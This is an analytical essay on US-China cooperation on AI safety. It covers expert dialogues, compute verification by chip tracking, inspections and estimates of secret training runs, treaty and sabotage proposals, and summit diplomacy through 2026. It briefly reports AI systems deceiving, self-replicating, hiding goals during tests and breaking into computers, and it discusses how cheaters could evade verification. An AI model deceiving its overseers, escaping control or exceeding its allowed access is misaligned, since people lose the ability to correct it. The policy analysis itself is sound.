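The nuclear lock is a poor model for much of AI safety. It didn't make the bomb more powerful, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback made chatbots far more useful. The lock also protected the weapon from unauthorised people, but a secret code wouldn't help against a misaligned superintelligent system, which would itself be trying to get around its safeguards.

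An alignment technique is much harder to test than a lock, which engineers could try to break, because the technique has to work on systems that don't exist yet. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that researchers often can't tell whether results from weaker models will hold for more powerful ones. The United States could therefore share a technique in good faith and give Chinese developers false confidence in it. If those developers released an open-weight model, users could also remove many of its safeguards.

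Chinese scholars have criticised the nuclear comparison more broadly. Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, argue that it overlooks how differently the two technologies work and affect the world. They also think it encourages people to treat American and Chinese AI policy as a repeat of the Cold War and to ignore everyone else. The second criticism matters for safety work because a method that only Washington and Beijing adopted would leave out developers in other countries and anyone who modifies an open-weight model. In 1962, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union controlled nearly all the world's nuclear weapons.

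In one respect, AI safety work is easier to share than nuclear weapons safety work was, because AI researchers can publish most of their work without government permission. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone creates it, so officials had to decide what they could tell Moscow.

### What researchers have agreed on

American and Chinese scientists have kept talking even when their governments did not. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior Chinese and Western researchers. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. The Shanghai meeting focused on misalignment and included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao.

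The Beijing meeting recommended red lines that no AI system should cross. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, a system would cross one by, for example, copying or improving itself autonomously, seeking power or deceiving its creators. After the Venice meeting, the scientists proposed requiring developers to convince their own governments that their systems wouldn't cross these lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also called for emergency planning and independent research on verification.

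These red lines need much more precise definitions. Many developers already use AI to help build the next generation of AI, so a ban on self-improvement has to specify how much human involvement it requires. Otherwise, an American company could say it complies because people approve each training run, while Chinese scientists believe it crossed the line months ago.

The Singapore Consensus covers research priorities rather than prohibitions. *Strengthening global AI Safety* reports that the 2025 edition reflected the views of more than 100 experts from 11 countries. Researchers met again in May 2026 and published a new edition in July, with contributors from 13 countries. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, all acting in a personal capacity.

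The new edition gives more attention to society's ability to withstand AI accidents and misuse, because efforts to prevent them have not been enough. It calls for shared incident reporting and for tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested. It also calls for ways to check the AI systems that developers now use to oversee other AI systems. But Casper and Mindermann warn that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. In those cases, stronger incentives to use them would have helped more than better research.

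Unofficial expert talks between the two countries have focused on understanding each other's terms and concerns. Brookings and Tsinghua University's CISS run the best-documented series. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, count 14 rounds since October 2019 and three glossary reports from each side. The work is slow. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, participants proposed 20 terms for AI risks and each side defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Publishing separate definitions at least shows where the two sides disagree.

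Another series of dialogues involves the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs. Tencent News' *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2025) lists Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor, among the Chinese participants. Xue also helped steer the 2026 Singapore Consensus, as did Yao. If Ding is right about trust, it helps that the same people keep meeting. But agreement among a few familiar experts may be weak evidence of what most researchers in their countries think, and even weaker evidence of what their governments will do.

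By September 2026, experts in both countries were pressing their governments to take up this work. Xiao (2026), in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, argued that official talks couldn't end the competition but could help both countries manage shared risks and gain confidence in each other's technical work. She noted that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and a co-founder of Z.ai, Tang Jie, had recently spoken publicly about AGI and the need for safety evaluations. The Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), urged the governments to agree on how to define urgent safety concerns and to share AI research.

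The published results of all these meetings are statements, glossaries and research agendas. This is mostly what Bucknall and colleagues call coordination. Joint tests and regular exchanges of incident reports between American and Chinese laboratories would require companies to reveal much more.

### Leaks, early releases and the law

Some safety work will inevitably help a rival's capabilities, but sharing it can still be worthwhile. Suppose the United States rates the harm from a global catastrophe at 100 and the harm from a Chinese victory at 50. If sharing a safety method lowers the chance of a Chinese system causing a catastrophe by 2 percentage points, expected harm falls by 2. If it also raises the chance of a Chinese victory by 1 point, expected harm rises by 0.5. Sharing would be worthwhile until that increase reached 4 points, or 2 points for someone who thinks a Chinese victory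 would be as bad as a catastrophe. These numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate the real ones with much confidence. But even a government that badly wants to win can gain from sharing a method if it prevents enough accidents and adds little to the rival's capabilities.

Critics can also object that safety techniques encourage developers to release systems earlier. Suppose an AI agent deletes a user's files once in every 1,000 tasks. Its developer thinks it is too unreliable to sell and uses it only internally, for 1,000 tasks a day, so it deletes files about once a day. A new technique then reduces the failure rate to one in 10,000. The developer starts selling the agent, and customers give it a million tasks a day. It now deletes files about 100 times a day, even though each task is safer than before.

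Customers may accept this because they also get a million useful tasks a day. The argument is more worrying for loss of control, since a technique might stop a model from misbehaving in tests without changing its goals. The developer would then release a dangerous system with more confidence. Rivals can reduce this risk by sharing ways to find faults as well as ways to fix them. A test that detects hidden goals gives a developer a reason to delay a release, though one in a hurry could treat a passed test as permission to go ahead.

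Legal barriers affect private exchanges more than published research. American academics may have to check whether foreign partners are on sanctions lists and whether export controls cover their work. Those controls generally don't apply to published research. An American laboratory can therefore put a safety method online for Chinese developers to use, but it might need a licence to explain the same method to them privately.

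Incident reports are harder to share. Since 2021 Chinese rules have barred companies from giving details of unpublished software flaws to foreign organisations other than the software's maker. Makers must also report flaws in their own products to China's industry ministry within two days. A Chinese laboratory might therefore be unable to warn an American competitor about a flaw in software that both use. An American laboratory that warned a Chinese software maker would have to assume that the Chinese government would soon learn of the flaw, possibly before American users had fixed it.

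Joint projects face the most resistance. The United States and Russia have run a space station together for decades, but since 2011 American law has barred NASA from working directly with China without special clearance. Congress could pass a similar law for AI laboratories. Bucknall and colleagues point out that existing security checks focus on who the partners are and give little weight to the particular technology. If their four criteria were added, reviewers could approve joint work on incident definitions within days and still stop a joint test that needed secret biological data.

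## How each side could check the other

A warning about an AI accident needs very little checking. Engineers who hear about a software flaw can look for it themselves, and a false warning wastes only a few days of their work. The laboratory that sent the warning also loses little if its rival never sends one back. A limit on AI development needs more checking, because a country that keeps to it while its rival cheats may fall behind for good. In the earlier example of a high-risk race, a country had to be about 57% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself, and 85% sure if losing would be a disaster. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that governments are much more likely to agree on rules they can reliably verify.

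*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two jobs. Inspectors have to check that a country uses its declared AI chips as it says it does, and that it has no large undeclared stock of them. Nuclear inspections work similarly. Countries that have given up nuclear weapons declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors then measure it and watch the sites (*Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, 2023). AI chips are harder to supervise than uranium in one respect, because a data centre can switch from answering customers' questions to training a new model without moving anything.

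### Counting and locating chips

Inspectors would start with chips because they are expensive and few factories can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at these factories could record each new chip and track it to its first owner.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates who owns the world's AI chips from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. Governments could demand the sales records themselves, but smugglers don't keep accurate records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that between 100,000 and 1 million Nvidia H100 chips have been smuggled into China. China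 also makes some of its own AI chips, so foreign inspectors would need access to its chip factories too.

A chip could also report its own location. It would sign its replies to a trusted server with a secret key, and the speed of the replies would show the farthest it could be from the server. But an owner who extracted the key could make another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough to stop a determined government from doing this.

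Some critics fear that chip tracking would lead to surveillance of everyone's computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers that an H100 costs about $40,000, so cheaper laptops and phones can't contain one, and that hundreds of small chips are a poor substitute. This is a good answer for now, but it will hold only as long as dangerous AI needs expensive hardware.

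### What a secret training run would look like

Large data centres are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues expect satellites to spot sites with more than 10,000 H100s by their size, electrical substations and heat. Satellites help only a little with sites of 1,000 chips and are useless for sites of 100. A government could try to hide a large site inside an aluminium smelter, which uses a similar amount of power, so inspectors would have to visit smelters as well.

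The following rough estimate shows how visible a secret run would be. Suppose that the run takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations, that each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, and that the developer wants to finish in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The number of chips is then

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 161,000.

At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including cooling and other equipment, the site would draw roughly 225 megawatts, as much as a small city. A developer that took a year instead could use about 40,000 chips and 55 megawatts, but satellites would probably find that site too.

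However, algorithms keep improving, so developers need fewer operations each year for the same result. If their efficiency triples every year, the same result will take a twenty-seventh of the operations after three years. That would require about 6,000 chips running for 90 days and drawing roughly 8 megawatts, as much power as an ordinary factory might use.

Estimates of this rate vary widely. Scher and colleagues take their figure of three from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). In that paper, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given result halves about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That range is equivalent to a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. Amodei guessed in 2025 that the rate was about four.

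| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed after three years | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 28,000 | 39 MW |
| 3 times | 6,000 | 8 MW |
| 4 times | 2,500 | 3.5 MW |
| 5.3 times | 1,100 | 1.5 MW |

Satellites could still find the site after three years at the slowest estimated rate of algorithmic progress, but at the fastest rate inspectors would have to rely on sales records and informants. A secret project may progress more slowly than these estimates, because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. But progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a 7.2-fold saving in computing power, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

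As algorithms improve, a limit on the number of operations gets weaker every year unless governments keep lowering it. If efficiency triples each year, then after a little over eight years 16 chips could do the work that originally took 161,000. Inspectors can't search every building that might hold 16 chips, so an agreement that has to last for decades also needs some way to slow research on algorithms.

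But the secret run would only reproduce what the best developers could do three years earlier. If legal development had continued in the meantime, other countries would have stronger systems and would have had time to prepare, but if everyone else had stopped, the cheater would be in the lead. A total halt therefore requires detecting much smaller projects than a slowdown does.

### Checking what the chips do

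Inspectors inside a data centre can count the chips, but they can't see what the chips are computing. One simple remedy is to limit the speed of the cables between chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering questions does, so slow connections would let a company run its existing models but make it very hard to train a large new one. This would stop working if researchers found good ways to train over slow connections.

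Inspectors could also check records of training runs. The data centre's operator declares each job, with its code, data and expected computing time. Inspectors then rerun a small part of the job on a computer that both sides trust and see whether the results match. They also need to know that the operator has declared every job. If the declared jobs account for 60% of a site's computing capacity but inspectors estimate from its power meters that 90% was in use, the operator has to explain the difference.

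These checks are still at the research stage. Nobody yet knows how to rule out code and data that a cheater designed to pass a partial rerun, and researchers can't estimate precisely how much power an efficient training run should use. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, totals alone aren't enough, because a cheater could disguise forbidden work as permitted work of the same size.

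Hardware could do some of the checking automatically. AI chips could keep a protected log of what they run, or separate devices could intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared job. Many chips already have security features that could help, but companies developed these mainly to keep out hackers. A government that wanted to cheat would have physical access to the chips and years to take them apart. China would also worry about hidden switches in American-designed chips, as Pakistan did about American locks for nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues think separate devices may be easier to trust because engineers from both countries could examine them before installation. Engineers could also add them to existing chips.

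The hardest thing to check is how people use a finished model. A company might obey a limit on training but still use thousands of copies of an existing model to search for better algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that checking every use of a model would probably require tight security around its development and perhaps new chips. In 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models didn't obviously seem capable of speeding up research much. Amodei's account of progress since the summer of 2026 suggests that this is no longer true, at least at Anthropic.

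### People who might talk

Whistleblowers and interviews need no new technology. A secret project needs researchers, technicians and people to supply its chips, and any of them might reveal it. If 200 people work on it and each independently has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is 87%.

Real projects would keep secrets better than this because they would choose loyal staff and watch them. Scher and colleagues propose voiding contracts that forbid people to report violations, and offering whistleblowers and their families asylum abroad. Even so, a Chinese engineer on a military base would risk prison and might be unable to get his family out, whereas an American engineer could go to a newspaper. Beijing would probably learn more from American whistleblowers than Washington would from Chinese ones, so American negotiators would have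 more reason to insist on inspections.

### Inspection and secrecy in 1946

The 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy failed partly because the United States wouldn't disarm without inspections and the Soviet Union wouldn't accept inspections while it was weaker. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented the plan to the United Nations that June. An international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of nuclear production, starting with uranium mines. An earlier American study had concluded that inspectors alone couldn't stop a government from diverting material from plants it ran itself. Under Baruch's plan, no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation.

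Soviet leaders saw the inspectors as potential spies. They were secretly building their own bomb, and foreigners with free access to Soviet industry would have found the project and learned where to aim American bombs. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and discuss controls later, and he refused to give up the veto. The United States wouldn't destroy its bombs in return for a promise it couldn't check. It was also protecting its own secrets, and that August Congress stopped officials from sharing them even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb.

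Both countries have reasons to be wary of AI inspections. American planners could use a full list of China's data centres to choose targets for sabotage, and a complete chip inventory would reveal which chips China had smuggled. American companies would worry about Chinese inspectors stealing their models.

By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos by satellite, so they could agree to limit nuclear missiles without letting inspectors in. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles went further and let American inspectors live outside a Soviet missile factory, where they could weigh and scan departing vehicles but not enter the plant. Satellites can't show what an AI data centre is computing, so an AI agreement needs devices that can check a narrow fact, such as whether any training run exceeded the agreed limit, without revealing the model or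 its data.

Even with the best devices, Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, governments would still have to trust the original declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. They would also have to trust each other not to use inspections for spying. He adds that monitoring can reveal a violation but can't give a government a reason to stay in the agreement as its power grows.

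### A halt, a slowdown or a short pause

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a five-hundredth of the run in the estimate above. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or much cheaper to train. Without this ban, if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a legal run could match the one in the estimate in less than six years.

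The draft allows challenge inspections of suspicious sites. A council, at first made up of the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection, and the host country would then have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the council decides by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which inspired this part of the draft, makes blocking much harder, because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote against it. Blocking an inspection under the draft would still look suspicious, and each country could act on its own intelligence.

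Even 24 hours may be too long. On Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100s could pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in under three hours, so inspectors would have to be at the largest data centres permanently. This part of the proposal has a precedent, since American regulators keep two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*. It describes "Plan A", a recommendation rather than a prediction, which would allow much more development. The United States and China would delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies would keep building more capable systems in monitored data centres until the mid-2030s, when the systems matched human geniuses, and then pause to work on alignment. They would publish their research so that nobody could gain a long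 lead from a secret algorithm.

*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) reports that the plan aims to track 98.5% of AI chips and allows one or two years for developing the verification technology. If the world had 20 million AI chips, the untracked 1.5% would be 300,000, nearly twice as many as the example run needs. Plan A can tolerate this better than MIRI's agreement because the declared projects would be far larger. But publishing every new algorithm would also help anyone with hidden chips.

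A short pause would be easier to check. In 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed a global convention, at which governments would negotiate rules for an intelligence explosion while developers briefly paused. A country that cheated during a pause of a few weeks would gain only a few weeks, though these could matter a great deal if AI were already improving itself rapidly. An agreement to slow down without stopping, the idea that gave the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" its title, would be harder to verify. Inspectors would have to measure how fast each country was improving its AI, including through research that needs few chips.

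The table compares the two most detailed proposals with an alternative in which countries threaten sabotage instead of signing a treaty.

| | MIRI's draft agreement | Plan A | Threatened sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Large training runs and research on more capable general AI | The use of large data centres | Any bid to dominate other countries through AI |
| Who checks | American and Chinese inspectors, with a joint technical body | Auditors at monitored data centres, under a joint American and Chinese system | Each country's intelligence services |
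| What follows a breach | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions and, if these fail, action to stop the project | The threat of destroying computing power | Anything from hidden interference with training to attacks on data centres |

### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterrence by sabotage in 2025. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the major powers are already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. If every government believed this, none would race, even without a signed agreement.

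A country can't carry out a threat to sabotage a data centre it doesn't know about, and an 8-megawatt site would be as hard for spies to find as for inspectors. The threat would also encourage governments to hide or bury their data centres, which would make any later agreement harder to verify.

False alarms would be more dangerous without a treaty, because a treaty would let Washington send inspectors before deciding whether to attack. Suppose there is a 10% chance in a given year that China is secretly racing. American intelligence would detect the project 90% of the time, but would also raise a false alarm in 5% of the years when China was not racing. Out of 1,000 such years, there would be 90 correct alarms and 45 false ones. If Washington attacked after every alarm, a third of its attacks would come in years when China was not racing.

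*To MAIM or not to MAIM* calls this kind of deterrence unrealistic and warns that AI competition gives countries a growing incentive to strike first. It recommends making AI systems harder to disable. That would make a surprise attack less tempting, but it would also weaken the threat that Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on. Nuclear deterrence also has the advantage that everyone would recognise a nuclear attack, whereas two governments could honestly disagree about whether a large training run was a bid for dominance or a commercial product.

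Sabotage makes more sense as a last resort within an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that carefully designed deterrence might complement cooperation, and both MIRI's draft and Plan A include the threat of force. Neither the United States nor China could impose sanctions on the other through a council where both have a veto, so each would comply mainly because it expected that cheating would lead the other to resume racing or do something worse.

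### How much certainty an agreement needs

No inspection system can prove that a country has no hidden chips. *AI Verification* (2021) applies a more practical standard, set by Paul Nitze, who negotiated arms agreements with the Soviet Union. An agreement is verifiable enough if each side can detect a militarily significant violation in time to prevent the cheater from benefiting. By this standard, a few hidden chips matter little, but inspectors need to discover a serious violation before the cheater has a secret AI system running.

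The low-risk payoffs from the earlier example show how good detection has to be to discourage cheating. A country that keeps the agreement gets 70, one that cheats without being caught gets 90, and one that is caught in time gets 40 because its rival starts racing too. Cheating has a lower expected payoff than keeping the agreement once the chance of timely detection is above 40%. If only half of all detections come in time, inspectors have to detect more than 80% of violations.

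Baker and colleagues want several layers of verification because three methods that each had a 20% chance of catching a cheater in time would together have a 49% chance, if they failed independently. But one well-planned project could defeat several methods at once by putting smuggled chips on a military base with carefully chosen staff.

A government also has to convince itself that its rival isn't cheating. Suppose Washington starts out 60% sure that Beijing will comply, and that inspectors would detect 50% of violations in time. If they find nothing, Washington can be 75% sure. This is enough if Washington needs to be 57% sure before it cooperates, but not if losing would be a disaster and it needs to be 85% sure. With an 80% detection rate, a clean inspection would make Washington 88% sure.

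Inspectors can report only whether each country has kept to the limit, without saying how good its models are. This may be safer, since more information can make a very close race more dangerous.

Checks on a temporary limit on the largest training runs could come close to these detection rates fairly soon, using satellites, sales records, resident inspectors and whistleblowers. The runs would need tens of thousands of chips, and a cheater would have only a few years to benefit from better algorithms. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* therefore calls for independent teams that try to defeat new verification systems and publish what they find, including failures. Until the systems withstand such tests, a government that thinks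 one hidden project could decide everything has good reason to refuse a decades-long halt, even if it would accept a limit for two or three years.

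## What Washington and Beijing have done so far

Neither the United States nor China has offered to limit how fast it develops AI, so there are no limits to verify yet. The two governments have discussed the dangers since 2023, and in September 2026 they promised to set up a channel for warning each other of AI accidents. How each treats its own companies gives some idea of how seriously it takes these talks, because a government that fears losing control of AI can take precautions at home without the other's agreement.

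### China's rules at home

China regulates public AI services more strictly than the United States. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Companies test their models under a national standard that took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination, breaches of trade secrets and violations of privacy. Companies draw the test questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable.

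Regulators enforce these rules. In the first stage of a campaign that began in April 2025, they acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps that digitally undressed people in photographs.

Hardly any of this deals with loss of control. A model could pass the tests for all 31 risks and still copy itself to another company's servers. The 2023 rules also exempt systems a company doesn't offer to the public, so they don't cover an agent a laboratory uses only for its own research. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers during training and testing, a stage the Chinese rules don't cover.

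Official Chinese documents discuss the danger of losing control of AI. In September 2024, a national standards committee published an AI safety framework, which warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. The 2025 edition made preventing loss of control one of its principles. But companies are not legally required to follow either edition. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 calls for closer monitoring of AI risks but leaves the details to later rules.

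Companies have also made voluntary promises. In May 2024 Zhipu AI, now better known as Z.ai, joined American and European developers in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed domestic commitments to create safety teams and test their models for dangerous behaviour. The domestic commitments are weaker because they don't require a company to set a level of risk at which it would stop.

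The most detailed Chinese plan for dealing with loss of control comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Their July 2025 framework sets a yellow line, at which a developer should add safeguards, and a red line, at which it should stop. When the laboratory tested leading models that summer, none crossed a red line, but some reasoning models crossed a yellow line for self-replication or deception. Those models are now more than a year old, and no regulator requires developers to use the framework.

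China also has an AI safety body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025. It is a network of universities and research institutes that represents China in international discussions. It can't require companies to hand over models for testing. Britain's AI Security Institute can't either, but developers regularly give it models to test before release.

Beijing could do much more with little extra effort. Companies already have to test their models before registering them, so regulators could require those tests to cover self-copying and deception. Regulators don't appear to have done so, which suggests that they still treat loss of control as a low priority compared with political content.

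### Two governments against a slowdown

China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a proposal for international rules that Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, says that AI should always remain under human control. It also opposes technological monopolies and groups of countries that obstruct others' AI development.

Beijing has since made access to AI its main selling point. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), Beijing presents the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

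China's commerce ministry reacted similarly to Amodei's plan for a slowdown, treating it as an American attempt to stay ahead. This objection applies to a slowdown that would keep China in second place. Beijing might find a slowdown on equal terms more acceptable, but it hasn't proposed one.

The American government has been just as opposed to slowing down. On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, on the morning of his summit with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave "super intelligence" exactly where it was and that China's position was the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that after the summit Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

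By November he sounded more flexible. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd, but not regulations that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". OpenAI alone was seeking a valuation of more than a trillion dollars that autumn, so almost any rule that delayed its products for long could fail this test. Some members of Congress want much stricter regulation. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA.

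With both governments against slowing down, they can most easily agree on measures that cost neither of them much time.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

After a summit, each government usually publishes its own account. A point that appears in both accounts is harder for either government to deny later, because both have publicly committed to it. An official's description in an interview is weaker evidence of agreement, because the other side hasn't endorsed it.

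Joe Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. Both governments' accounts of the meeting said they would hold official talks on AI, and the American account mentioned the risks of advanced systems. Neither mentioned an emergency line, but in May 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that Xi and his foreign minister had seemed serious at Woodside about wanting a "red phone for AI". If so, the two countries took almost three years to put that idea in writing.

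The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and the published accounts were polite. Chinese state radio, as carried by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, described a professional and constructive exchange about technical risks and global governance, and said China had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. According to the American account, the United States raised concerns about China's misuse of AI.

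Participants remembered the talks as a failure. Four told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

American officials disagree about whether the Chinese delegates meant what they said. Sullivan thinks they did, and that misalignment and loss of control seem abstract in China because it is less focused on AGI than the United States is. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in AGI or as ignorant of its risks as it claims. Some American officials also fear that Beijing will say it is behind to win concessions, as they think it did when it joined the World Trade Organization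 and when it negotiated over hacking with the Obama administration.

The September 2024 safety framework gives Remler some support. It came out only four months after Geneva and described AI competing with people for control, so at least some officials in Beijing took the idea seriously. But experts wrote it, not the diplomats who went to Geneva. The diplomats also had a reason to play down the danger, because admitting it could have strengthened the American case for keeping advanced chips out of China.

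Biden and Xi still reached one agreement before Biden left office. When they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, both governments wrote that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal". The agreement would allow an AI system to watch for incoming missiles and recommend a response, as long as a person made the decision. The Los Angeles Times describes it more broadly, as an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

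This gap could be dangerous. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A person was in control, but the outcome depended on how much he trusted the machine. A more impressive system might be harder to doubt. The Lima statement also includes no way for the two countries to check on each other, though neither has much reason to cheat, since both want to keep a computer from starting a nuclear war.

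### From Beijing to Washington in 2026

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but found it much more laissez-faire about AI and not particularly interested. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025) reports that when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, Xi listed AI among possible areas for cooperation, along with telecom fraud and infectious diseases. How the White House responded is unclear.

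In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed Washington and Beijing because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, officials discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel. Even then, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI.

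The White House's summary of the Beijing summit, *Fact Sheet* (2026), opens with a promise to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The main news about AI came from an interview in which Bessent said that the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026).

Chinese and American specialists judged the result differently. A commentary from Shanghai's Fudan University (2026) said the summit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a Stanford collection of expert views, called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

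Another four months passed before the two sides held a dialogue on AI, in New York in September, during trade talks between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry called it their first, which overlooks the earlier talks in Geneva, but it seems to have been the first since Trump returned to office. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

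The proposal became a written commitment within a week. According to the White House text quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and committed to hold the next exchange by November and set up a channel for SI incidents. China's foreign ministry published the same three points in its list of results, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. This is the two governments' firmest commitment on AI so far, because both published it and it includes a deadline.

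But the two texts use different names for the technology. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported it that way. Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", and it still writes "artificial intelligence". The difference matters only if someone has to decide what counts as an "SI incident". Since Washington uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, such an incident could be anything from a billing error to an agent that nobody can switch off.

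Trade officials are running the talks. Bessent and He meet often, so the subject is unlikely to be forgotten. But a quarrel over tariffs could end the AI talks too, and the current trade truce runs only until January. The Treasury also helped write the chip rule of 16 November, so the department that wants accident reports from China is also restricting China's access to chips.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

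Nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also said they wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

There is much less written record of the meeting on 19 November. According to China's state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. The agreement on military decisions comes from Bessent's television interview the next day, and VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included it. So Beijing has confirmed a general principle, but the only source for the specific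 rule is an American official.

Bessent also described the rule in two ways. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that no major military operation should start without a human involved. If a general ordered an attack and a drone then chose its own targets, that would break the first version but not the second, because a person started the operation.

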